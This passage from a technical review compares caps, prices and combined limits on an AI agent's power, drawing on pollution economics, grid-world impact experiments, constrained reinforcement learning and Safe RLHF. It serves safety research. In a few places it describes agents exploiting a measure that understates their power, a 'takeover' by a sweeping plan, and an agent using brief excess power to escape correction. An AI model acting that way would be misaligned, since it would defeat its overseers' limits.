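The price does worse here partly because it is low. At a price of 1/6, a sweeping variant would also need a reading below 4, and the two rules would fail equally often. Both rules become unsafe as the search grows unless the measure improves. If the standard deviation falls to 1 unit, the chance of failure with 1,000 variants drops to about 3% under the price of 0.1 and one in a million under the cap. These figures assume that large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies, which would not be true of a measure that completely misses some kind of power.

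The rules also differ in when the agent gains from a measure that understates its power. Under a price, every unit the measure misses raises the agent's score, so the agent favours plans whose power is understated, even when it uses little. Under a cap, an understated reading helps only if it makes a plan that exceeds the limit appear to meet it.

A cap can also need less measurement than a price. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out but easy to check whether certain equipment is installed. He concludes that prices may be at a great disadvantage when a pass-or-fail test is much cheaper than a continuous reading. Checking whether an agent has administrator rights is a test of this kind, unlike estimating its attainable value across many goals. But the test covers only the rights the designer thought to check, so the agent may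 still gain power in another way.

### A charge that rises with the harm

Kaplow and Shavell's main objection to Weitzman is that his comparison assumes a constant price per unit. If the designer instead charges the agent dP²/2, exactly the expected harm, the agent maximizes

(a + θ)P − cP²/2 − dP²/2

which is the designer's own objective. It then chooses the ideal amount of power for every θ and achieves 10.1 in both cases of the table. The designer needs to know only d, whereas the best cap also depends on a and c.

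They also point out that a cap is a special kind of charge, zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it, so the best charge cannot do worse than the best cap. They show that when the harm is uncertain, the designer should charge its expected value, provided the harm is unrelated to the producer's private information.

Weitzman acknowledged that a full schedule of prices would be better in theory, but he thought it too complicated to communicate. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, likewise observe that regulators rarely use the elaborate schemes economists propose. Complexity is a weaker objection for software, which can apply a complicated formula as easily as a constant price.

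Estimating the harm is the harder problem. A designer may have good data on the damage an agent can do with an ordinary login, but almost none on what it could do with control of a whole network. If the designer underestimates the harm from that much control, the penalty will be too low where a mistake would be worst. To set a cap, the designer must still judge where serious danger begins, but not how bad the harm would be beyond that point.

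Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on developers cannot achieve the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their expectations. They propose testing some systems in a restricted setting first, then deciding whether to release or withdraw them. A designer could similarly start an agent with a low cap on its power and raise the cap only after a trial.

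### A price below a ceiling

A simpler option is to combine a constant price with a cap. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed such a scheme for pollution. A firm holds licences for a certain amount of pollution. It receives a payment for each licence it doesn't use and pays a higher charge for each unit beyond its licences, so each unit costs it a low price up to the licensed amount and a high price above it. Kaplow and Shavell cite the paper as showing that mixed schemes are better than a constant tax or a fixed quantity alone.

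The original scheme does not strictly limit pollution, since a firm can always pollute more if it pays. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) describes such hybrids as capping the permit price rather than the quantity of pollution. For an AI agent, the designer can create a hard limit by making the upper charge prohibitive or by enforcing the limit from outside. Under the combined rule from the four-plan example, the agent then economizes on power below the limit and stops at it.

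With c = 1 and d = 4, a price of 7.2 and a cap of 2.2 give the ideal result. When θ is −1, the price keeps the agent at 1.8 units. When θ is 1, the agent would use 3.8 units at that price, but the cap limits it to 2.2. With c = 4 and d = 1, a price of 1.8 and the same cap also give the ideal result. The combination achieves this only because θ has two possible values. With more values, the best combination is still at least as good as the better of the cap alone and the price alone, because setting λ to zero leaves only the cap and setting B very high leaves only the price.

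The cap also helps when the measure understates power. If the website agent has a cap of 4 as well as a price of 0.1, a variant of the sweeping plan must pass both tests. With 100 variants, the chance of a takeover is 13%, the same as under the cap alone, compared with 90% under the price alone. The combination still depends on the power measure, and the designer must choose both the cap and the price, which may take a lot of work to tune in training.

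felipecalerof proposes a similar structure for companies. A hard cap on the computing power used for research would address risks that could arise suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and a progressive tax just below the cap would address harms that grow more smoothly. A company could earn a higher cap by submitting an approved safety case, an argument backed by evidence that it can manage the additional risk. Similarly, when an agent stops at its ceiling and explains why the task needs more power, its request gives the designer some of the information about θ that a cap otherwise ignores.

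## Experiments in small simulated worlds

The agents in the worked examples know the utility and power of every plan. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate these numbers, and errors in the estimates can change its behaviour as much as the rule it follows. Researchers have studied such agents in grid worlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a small map, and in other simple simulations. The experiments measured side effects, safety costs and time, but not what an agent could attain across many goals, and none compared a budget on an agent's own power with a penalty on it. They do compare hard and soft limits on other quantities, and many of the results follow from arithmetic that applies equally to power.

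### Impact as a second objective

Most learning agents maximize a single reward. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) gave an agent one reward for its task and another for its impact on the world. They describe their study as the first to explicitly treat impact reduction as a problem with several objectives.

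Their impact reward comes from a potential Φ, a number attached to each state of the world:

impact reward = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose Φ is 0 when every door is closed and −1 when any door is open. An agent receives −1 when it opens a door and +1 when it closes it again. Without discounting, these rewards add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so for a given first state the total depends only on the last one. This form of penalty works better for side effects than for power, because an agent that took administrator rights over a network, used them and gave them up before the end would receive no net penalty.

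The study tested several ways to choose actions from the two rewards, all based on lexicographic ordering. In the version that later work adopted, the agent separately estimates each action's future task reward and future impact reward. It caps the impact estimates at a threshold and picks the action with the highest capped estimate, using the task estimate only to break ties.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also found that noisy estimates cause problems for such rules. In the website example, the middle plan uses exactly 4 units of power. If an agent with a cap of 4 has estimates that fluctuate evenly around the true value, it rejects the middle plan about half the time. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, an error of 0.1 units changes the plan's score by only 0.01. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) predicts that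 such problems will be more common with neural networks, which add approximation errors. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, even without noise, the threshold version of Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, lacks the theoretical guarantees of the original.

### Four worlds and three rules

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested the threshold rule in four worlds from the earlier study:

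- **Breakable bottles:** The agent delivers two bottles from one end of a five-square corridor to the other. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square in between, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- **Unbreakable bottles:** The layout is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Sokoban:** A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take more steps and push it aside in a way that it can reverse.
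- **Doors:** The agent can take a long corridor or a shortcut through two doors. The best solution is to take the shortcut and close the doors behind it.

The agent loses 1 point of task reward per step and earns 25 points for each bottle delivered or 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers judged the agent by a score hidden from it, which equals the task reward minus 50 points for each broken bottle, 25 for each wall touching the box at the end, or 10 for each door left open.

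They compared the threshold rule with a plain weighted sum, which adds the task and impact rewards with equal weight and so acts as a penalty with λ = 1. They also designed several smooth scores, which transform each reward before adding them. The most successful used

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

The logarithm reduces the value of each further gain, and the exponential increases the weight of each further loss. The agent can still accept more impact in exchange for task reward, but each further increase in impact takes more reward to offset.

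Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and then ran for another 100 without learning. The researchers repeated every test 100 times. The average hidden scores during and after learning were:

| World | Threshold rule | Weighted sum | Smooth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles, during | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.54 |
| Breakable bottles, after | 36.00 | 27.42 | 36.00 |
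| Unbreakable bottles, during | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.99 |
| Unbreakable bottles, after | 43.63 | 43.70 | 43.64 |
| Sokoban, during | 10.76 | −14.97 | −10.29 |
| Sokoban, after | 40.00 | −4.00 | 4.36 |
| Doors, during | 3.87 | −0.47 | 4.38 |
| Doors, after | 43.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 |

After training, the threshold rule had the best score in three worlds and was within 0.07 points of the best in the fourth. During training, the smooth score did better in every world except Sokoban. After training, the smooth score matched the threshold rule only outside Sokoban, although the abstract says that both reach the same optimal performance after learning. The smooth score's average in Sokoban was 4.36, which means that the agent found the safe route in 19 of 100 runs if every run ended with a score of either 40 or −4.

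### How the threshold rule stalls

The breakable-bottles world shows why an agent using the threshold rule can learn slowly. The safe solution is to make two trips with one bottle each, because the agent drops bottles only when it carries two. But an agent that is still exploring sometimes picks up both and then can't put one down.

To finish from there, the agent must cross three squares, each with a 10% chance of a drop, so it has a 27% chance of breaking a bottle. Random exploratory moves can make the crossing longer and riskier. Staying put breaks nothing, so the agent prefers to stay once the estimated risk of crossing exceeds the threshold. It loses a point of task reward at every step, but task reward is only a tiebreaker. In some repetitions, its task score stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with the results from the smooth score until near episode 4,000.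 By then the agent explored less and no longer got into this position.

The smooth score always gives the task some weight, so finishing can still score higher than stopping. Whether this is better than the threshold rule depends on what the impact represents. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold rule's behaviour is probably right when impact is a safety requirement and the task is optional. If a broken bottle were a serious accident, for example, a designer would want the agent to stop.

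They also suggest a test for when a stalled agent should ask a person for help. The agent should ask if a plain weighted sum would have chosen an action the stricter rule forbids and no other usable plan remains. If both rules favour doing nothing, it need not ask. For an agent with a power budget, this test would separate tasks that need more power from tasks that are not worth doing.

The threshold rule also had an advantage in this comparison because its threshold, unlike the smooth score, had been tuned to these worlds. A designer who guessed the threshold could get worse results than those in the table.

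### Changing the units

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with the task reward or the impact reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. By the theorems about single choices, rescaling the task reward should affect the weighted sum but not the threshold rule, while rescaling the impact reward should affect both. The average scores after training in two of the worlds were:

| Change to the rewards | Doors: threshold | Doors: sum | Doors: smooth | Sokoban: threshold | Sokoban: sum | Sokoban: smooth |
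|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 25 | 43 | 40 | −4 | 4.36 |
| Task × 100 | 43 | 25 | 43 | 40 | −4 | 3.04 |
| Task × 0.01 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Impact × 100 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Impact × 10 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 40 | −4 | 40 |
| Impact × 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 43 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Impact × 0.01 | 25 | 25 | 25 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The threshold rule behaves as the theory predicts. Its final score hardly changed in any of the four worlds when the task reward varied by a factor of 10,000. But when the impact reward was cut to a tenth, the agent left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner, presumably because a violation that should have measured 1 now measured 0.1 and fell within the threshold. Multiplying the impact reward by 100, which overstates impact, lowered the rule's final score in the unbreakable-bottles world from 43.63 to 37.80.

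The weighted sum fails in the doors world because it gives the impact reward too little weight. The agent earns 45 points of task reward if it leaves both doors open and 43 if it closes them. Leaving them open lowers the impact reward by 1 point, so with equal weights the agent prefers 45 − 1 = 44 to 43. The hidden score then deducts 20 points for the two open doors, which leaves the 25 in the table. The agent closes the doors only if each point of impact reward counts for more than 2 points of task reward. Multiplying the impact reward by 10 is enough here, but in Sokoban the agent behaved safely only when the factor was 100. A penalty weight that works in one world therefore can't be relied on in the other.

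For a weighted sum, dividing the task reward by 10 is equivalent to multiplying the impact reward by 10, so any difference between the two results must come from chance or details of the learning process. In the doors and Sokoban worlds, the results agree. In the breakable-bottles world, the weighted sum scored 26.38 with the impact reward divided by 100 and 16.25 with the task reward multiplied by 100, so even an average over 100 repetitions can vary widely there.

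Under the smooth score, the agent should choose the closed doors in the original world, because they score ln(44) = 3.78 and the open doors score ln(46) + 1 − e = 2.11. Leaving the doors open raises the task part of the score by only 0.044. Multiplying the task reward by 100 hardly changes this gain, which depends mostly on the ratio between the two routes' task rewards. Dividing the impact reward by 10 lowers the penalty for open doors from 1.72 to 0.105, which still deters the agent. Dividing it by 100 lowers the penalty to 0.010, and the agent leaves the doors open. The table shows the same change in behavior.

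The researchers had predicted that the smooth score would cope best when the scale of the impact reward changed, but it showed no clear advantage. During learning, it did significantly better than the threshold rule in 6 of the 16 tests with a rescaled impact reward and significantly worse in 2, according to the markings in their table, although they report 5 wins in the text. In the breakable-bottles world, dividing the impact reward by 100 reduced the smooth score's final result to 7.01, compared with 17.32 for the threshold rule and 26.38 for the weighted sum. The researchers concede in their discussion of the experiment that the prediction failed, but in their conclusion they still present the smooth score as better able to respond to rescaling.

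### Rounding and large prizes

Smith and colleagues tested whether smoothness explained the faster learning by rounding the agent's estimates before applying the smooth score. Coarse rounding hides small differences between actions, much as a threshold does. In the breakable-bottles world, the average score during learning was 6.61 with impact estimates rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 with steps of 1, and 1.39 with steps of 100. Rounding task estimates to steps of 100 lowered the score much further, to −40.38. In the unbreakable-bottles world, however, coarser impact estimates slightly improved the score, from 27.94 to 28.77. The results therefore support the smoothness explanation mainly in the breakable-bottles world, where the threshold rule had stalled.

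Another experiment tested what happens when one reward becomes very large. Two agents collected food, drink and gold on different squares, and each step on the gold square used up some food and drink. One agent used the smooth score, which has no upper limit. The other used an older score that transforms each reward into −e⁻ˣ and so can never rise above zero. When gold was worth 0.1 per step, each agent spent about 4 of the last 5,000 steps on it. When gold was worth 1.6, the agent with the smooth score spent 258 steps on it and the other spent 40.

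Under the older score, visits to the gold square peaked when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined at higher values, because more gold could hardly raise the score. This is the effect that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted from a bounded task score. A logarithm reduces the value of a large prize but doesn't cap that value, so a large enough prize can still outweigh a given penalty.

### Strict priority in risky worlds

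Skalse and colleagues compared their methods for strict priority with three existing methods for constrained learning. Their agents first minimized a safety cost and then maximized reward. One existing method kept the expected cost below a limit, another limited the probability that the cost exceeded a set amount, and the third set bounds on both reward and cost. The researchers ran each method ten times in each of three environments. The methods' goals differed, because an agent with a limit can incur cost up to that limit, even when an agent minimizing cost would avoid it.

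In the first environment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and incurred a cost if the cart left a safe region. All the methods learned fairly safe behaviour except the one that limited the probability of a high cost. Among the safe agents, the value-based version of strict priority earned the most reward, about as much as agents trained with no safety constraint. The two versions that adjust a policy directly reduced the cost further but earned the least reward.

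The second environment was a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward, as can happen under strict priority when idling is the safest option. The other two strict-priority agents were about as safe as those with an average or probability limit, and they earned more reward, so strict priority does not always make an agent idle.

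In the third environment, the agent drove a car through a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. All the methods learned to earn more reward, but they caused about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random. Skalse and colleagues count this in favour of strict priority, since their agents "fail gracefully" by pursuing the second objective when the first is too difficult. That is a doubtful advantage for a safety limit, because an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions should arguably stay out of the intersection. Strict priority does not make it stop if it sees no difference in risk between its options.

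### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

The theorems about single choices also predict that an agent under a penalty will skip some useful plans, such as the middle plan in the website example. Shah and Jeewa (2025) observed this with learning agents in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. In their first test, an agent steers a submarine to one of several treasures. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach, and each step loses the agent 1 point. The world has ten best trade-offs, which are routes where neither value nor time can be improved without worsening the other.

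They trained agents with 11 different weightings of treasure against time, from all weight on one to all weight on the other, and averaged the results over ten trials. With the weighted sum, the agents settled on only two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. On a graph of value against time, the other eight lie below the straight line between these two, like the middle plan, so no weighting would make any of them the single best choice. Capping time at the length of the route to a given treasure would make that treasure the best choice.

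The loss barely affects a standard measure of quality, which is how much of the space of possible outcomes the solutions dominate. The weighted sum's two solutions scored 97% of what all ten scored together. A designer who relied on this measure alone would not notice that most of the moderate options were missing.

Shah and Jeewa also tried a rule that picks the action with the smallest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. In principle it can select options below the line, but it retained only three of the ten. Both rules found some solutions during learning and later lost them. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many trade-offs at once instead of combining the rewards into one score, found nine.

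In the second test, the agent collected different kinds of shapes on a much larger map, with three objectives. The agents trained with 64 weightings, but the weighted sum found only 12 distinct solutions and the shortfall rule found 9, according to the paper's table (14 and 11 in its text). The weighted sum did better here, so its weakness depends on how the objectives trade off against each other. Nobody knows the full set of best solutions in this world. Pareto Q-learning could not find it because the method stores separate estimates for every combination of state and action, and there were too many combinations.

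## Training neural networks with constraints or fixed penalties

Training improves a neural network's score through repeated small changes to its parameters. If the network also has to respect a limit, the designer can subtract a penalty with a fixed weight from the score, or state the limit and let the training procedure adjust the weight until the network meets it. Researchers have compared these approaches on the number of active connections in a network, unsafe behavior by simulated robots and the harmfulness of a language model's answers. None of these quantities is power, but the difficulties of choosing a weight or meeting a limit also apply to power because the formulas are the same. Power is harder to measure, because a designer can only estimate what an agent could achieve, whereas a simulator can count a robot's collisions exactly.

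### An example that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper they have since revised, argue that a designer with a non-negotiable requirement should train with a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. Their first reason is that the two can give different answers, however carefully the designer chooses the weight. Their example is

minimize cos(x), subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

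Here cos(x) is the task loss and sin(x) is the limited quantity. As x increases, the loss falls and the limited quantity rises, so it is best to increase x until sin(x) reaches ε. With ε = 0.6, this gives x ≈ 0.644 and a loss of 0.8.

The penalty version minimizes cos(x) + c sin(x), where c is the penalty weight. This sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it rises and then falls between them, so its minimum is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused and has a loss of 1. No weight gives the constrained solution, x = 0.644. The correct Lagrange multiplier for this limit is 0.75, but at that weight x = 0.644 has a penalized loss of 1.25, the highest in the range.

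For the same reason, no penalty could have made the website agent choose its middle plan. A lottery between 0 and π/2 would again meet the limit on average, but the designer would have to keep two networks, and 60% of the draws would select the one that breaks the limit.

Stating the constraint is not enough to solve the example. With the usual multiplier updates, x oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped update to reach the right answer at every limit they tried. That update is equivalent to adding a second penalty on the square of the violation, which turns the hill into a valley near the limit. With ε = 0.6, a term of (ρ/2)(sin(x) − 0.6)² does this for any ρ above about 1.95.

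### The search for a usable weight

Their second reason is the cost of finding a weight. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. The researchers started with a very low and a very high penalty weight, then repeatedly tried a value in between until the result was within one percentage point of the target:

| Training run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
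|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which a constrained method needed only one run. They timed a constrained run at 8.3 minutes and a penalized run at 8.2, so seven penalized runs would take about 57 minutes. They write that too high a penalty weight hurts performance, but training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so the experiment mainly shows how long the search takes. The network they accepted is slightly over the 50% limit, so a designer who treated that limit as strict would have to use the network from run 6 or keep searching.

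The second experiment used a simple classifier and 400 points, split evenly between two classes. The classifier had to assign the first class an average probability of at least 70%, which forced it to make mistakes. The researchers tried 20 values from 0 to 100 as penalty weights, then the same values as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalty weights brought the average probability within a point of 70%. Weights up to 1 left it between 50% and 54%, a weight of 2.15 raised it to 75% with 74% accuracy, and larger weights raised it to at least 89% with accuracy near 50%. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, at 84% accuracy. Of the other five, four were too small to raise the multiplier fast enough, and the fifth was zero, which left it unchanged.

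The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the penalty weights tested, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a weight that works. But a usable weight has to lie in a narrow range, whereas almost any step size above 0.002 succeeded. For a limit on power, failed trials can be dangerous as well as expensive, because every run with too low a weight would produce an agent with more power than the designer intended.

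### Stated limits and accountability

The third reason is that outsiders can check a constraint more easily than a penalty. They can test whether "at most 50% of connections are active" is true, and object if someone raises the limit to 60%. A penalty weight of 0.221 sets no explicit limit, so lowering it to 0.1 looks like routine tuning even though it also relaxes the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe answers. Under a fixed penalty, training may produce a model that gives a few unsafe answers in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having to state that trade-off openly.

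This argument supports publishing a limit more than it supports any particular training method. A developer could train with a penalty, announce a limit and let an auditor test the finished model against it. Ramirez and colleagues grant that anyone can still measure the level a penalized model reaches, but they point out that training with a penalty sets no level to compare it with. A stated power limit would also be only as reliable as the power measure. If a developer dropped some auxiliary goals from the list, an agent's measured power could fall from 6 to 4 without any change in the agent or the published limit.

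They accept penalties for preferences that have no natural threshold, and their criticism does not cover penalties that apply only to violations. They also concede that constrained training can be hard. Training usually estimates the violation from small batches of data, so the multiplier responds to noise, and it may oscillate or diverge. Damping helps but adds settings that the designer has to tune.

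A network that satisfies a limit during training may still break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalty has the same weakness. That is a fair answer when comparing the two methods, but the designer of a power limit still has no guarantee, because a deployed agent may encounter opportunities to gain power that never came up in training.

### Why multipliers overshoot

The usual update makes the multiplier reflect the whole history of violations, which engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace the overshooting to this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier rises for as long as the agent is over its limit, so it is highest when the agent gets back to the limit, and it then pushes the agent well below. The multiplier falls while the agent is below the limit, and by the time the agent returns,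 the multiplier is too low to hold it there.

Suppose an agent has a limit of 4 units of power and currently uses 6. A price of 2 would hold its power steady, and in each round its power falls by however much the price exceeds 2, or rises by the shortfall. The price starts at 2. Before each round it rises by a quarter of the agent's excess over 4 units, or falls by a quarter of the shortfall. Stooke and colleagues' remedy includes a proportional term, which responds to the present violation alone. In the last column, this term adds half of the current excess to the price for one round only:

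| After round | Power, usual update | Power, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 4.0 |

With the usual update, the agent exceeds 6 units again after 12 rounds and the cycle repeats. The proportional term raises the penalty weight early and removes that increase as soon as the violation ends. Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which raises the weight when the violation is growing.

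Making the multiplier respond instantly would not help. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the λ least favorable to a given policy is the maximum allowed if the policy is over budget and zero if it is under. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and replace the objective with one that avoids the jumps between these two values.

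*LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints at once, damped multipliers tracked the limits fairly steadily only within a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, with the plain and damped updates as special cases. It was tested only in simulation. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concluded that plain multipliers may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial. This concern would apply to an agent that could use a brief excess of power to escape correction.

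### Benchmarks with simulated robots

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) became a common test for these methods. Its simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur a cost when they touch hazards. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared agents trained with a multiplier to agents trained without a limit on 12 of the Safety Gym tasks. On the easier goal task for a wheeled car, the agents with a multiplier earned 80% of the unconstrained agents' return with 48% of the violations. On five of the harder tasks, they had low violation rates but did almost no useful work, earning less than 3% of the unconstrained return.

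Some of this loss occurred because the agents could not observe how close they were to a violation. When Quint and colleagues gave the agent this information, its return on the harder car-pushing task rose from 2.5% to 26% of the unconstrained level, and its violations fell from 12% to 9%. On the easiest goal task, the same information cut violations by more than half but also lowered the return from 92% to 75%.

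A much larger comparison comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. They built eight robot tasks with three levels of difficulty and trained each agent for 500 million steps, with ten repetitions and the same cost limit of 25. The methods were:

- **Fixed penalty:** subtract the cost from the reward with a weight of 1.
- **Multiplier and damped multiplier:** the usual update, and the version with proportional and derivative terms.
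- **Rising penalty:** increase the penalty weight while the agent is over the limit and lower it otherwise.
- **Constrained update:** allow only small changes to the policy, chosen to keep the expected cost within the limit.
- **Alternating update:** improve the reward when the cost is within the limit, and reduce the cost when it isn't.
- **Budget in the state:** show the agent its remaining budget, as in *Saute RL*.

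Over all 24 combinations of task and difficulty, the finished agents did as follows:

| Method | Within the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| Damped multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| Rising penalty | 71% | 8 |
| Constrained update | 83% | 6 |
| Alternating update | 58% | 3 |
| Budget in the state | 25% | 1 |

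The first column doesn't show how far the agents exceeded the limit. At the middle difficulty, the damped multiplier failed on four tasks, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. The fixed penalty, with a weight of 1, failed on the box-pushing task at all three levels, with costs of 151, 333 and 418, the last almost 17 times the limit. On a task where a humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit, the same weight kept the cost at 1.5 or less, leaving nearly all of the allowance unused. Tomilin and colleagues used this weight throughout and did not vary it in their published tuning tests, so a penalty tuned for each task might have done better.

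The results at the easiest level of three tasks show that the constrained methods also differ greatly in how much work the agent still does:

| Method | Push a box: return | Push a box: cost | Run under a speed limit: return | Run under a speed limit: cost | Walk with raised legs: return | Walk with raised legs: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 64.5 | 227.7 | 5,376 | 1,153 | 16.8 | 59.5 |
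| Fixed penalty | 26.9 | 150.8 | 2,221 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 23.0 |
| Multiplier | 26.6 | 17.6 | 2,443 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Rising penalty | 47.7 | 26.7 | 1,626 | 19.3 | 16.6 | 12.1 |
| Constrained update | 64.3 | 24.4 | 228 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The agent trained with constrained updates matched an unconstrained agent at pushing boxes and incurred about a ninth of the cost, but it barely learned the other two tasks. At the hardest level of the walking task, a six-legged robot has to keep four of its feet off the ground. Every method with a multiplier, a rising penalty, or constrained or alternating updates kept the cost far below the limit but earned almost no reward, while the fixed-penalty agent walked and incurred a cost of 116.

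General training settings can affect the return more than the choice between these methods does. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far the policy could move in one update, the return on the box-pushing task rose from about 30 to about 81 for both multiplier methods and the rising penalty, which is more than the unconstrained agent earned with the original setting. Costs stayed close to 25. Costs were much less sensitive to settings than returns were, except for the method that puts the budget in the state. On the goal task, one setting of that method's budget discount gave a cost of about 100, and another gave a return below zero. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about which methods respect a limit than about which leave the agent most useful.

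The finished agents' costs also don't show how far each method exceeded the limit during training. On the running task, the multiplier, damped multiplier and rising penalty all exceeded the limit during training but met it at the end. The rising penalty learned fastest on average, but it had the largest violations during training on seven of the eight tasks, and on the running task its average excess was larger than the limit itself. The damped multiplier had smaller violations than the plain one wherever either exceeded the limit, as Stooke and colleagues intended.

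With a plain multiplier, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return by more than raising it to 35 increased it, as the theory of average budgets predicts. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) found that with a limit of zero, training with multipliers became too unstable to earn a reasonable return on Safety Gym. If a designer wants an agent never to hold some permission, the limit is zero, and removing the permission is probably more reliable than training the agent not to use it. *RECREG* (2026) supports this for safety constraints. A multiplier method with a squared penalty reduced violations less than two methods that override unsafe actions, probably because its penalty fluctuated, though it earned more return.

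An adjustable weight also has less of an advantage when the fixed weight is well chosen. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one chosen on training tasks, using the same trained network for both. The adaptive multiplier lowered the violation rate by 1 percentage point in one environment and by about 2 points in two others, and in one of those it also lowered the return.

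### Language models under a harm limit

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. This single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF (2023) separates them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that in Safe RLHF, people judge the two qualities separately and a second model learns to predict harm. Training maximizes helpfulness, using a multiplier to keep the expected harm score below a limit.

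Safe RLHF limits the average harm of a model's answers, so many harmless answers can offset a few harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* also objects that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that a model meets even this average limit. The paper's method guarantees that the trained model meets the limit with high probability.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives recent results on both objectives. It compares ordinary RLHF, Safe RLHF and its own method, PbCRL, which infers the constraint from human preferences. The win rates show how often each model's answers beat those of the model before this training:

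| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Reward score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

The constrained models score better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which the paper explains by a positive correlation between the two in this data. The correlation can't fully explain the result, because a model trained only for reward should score at least as high on reward as one that must also respect a limit. The ordinary RLHF model had evidently not reached its best possible reward, so the table doesn't show how much a harm limit reduces helpfulness. Low power is also less likely than harmlessness to go along with usefulness, since extra access often helps with a task.

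Oscillation is a particular problem here because developers deploy the final version of the model, but the standard guarantees for multipliers cover an average over many versions, as with the website agent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses "optimistic" steps for both the model and the multiplier, and proves that the final version converges under its assumptions.

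Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, go back to a fixed weight but charge only for expected harm above the limit:

maximize reward − λ × max(expected harm − limit, 0)

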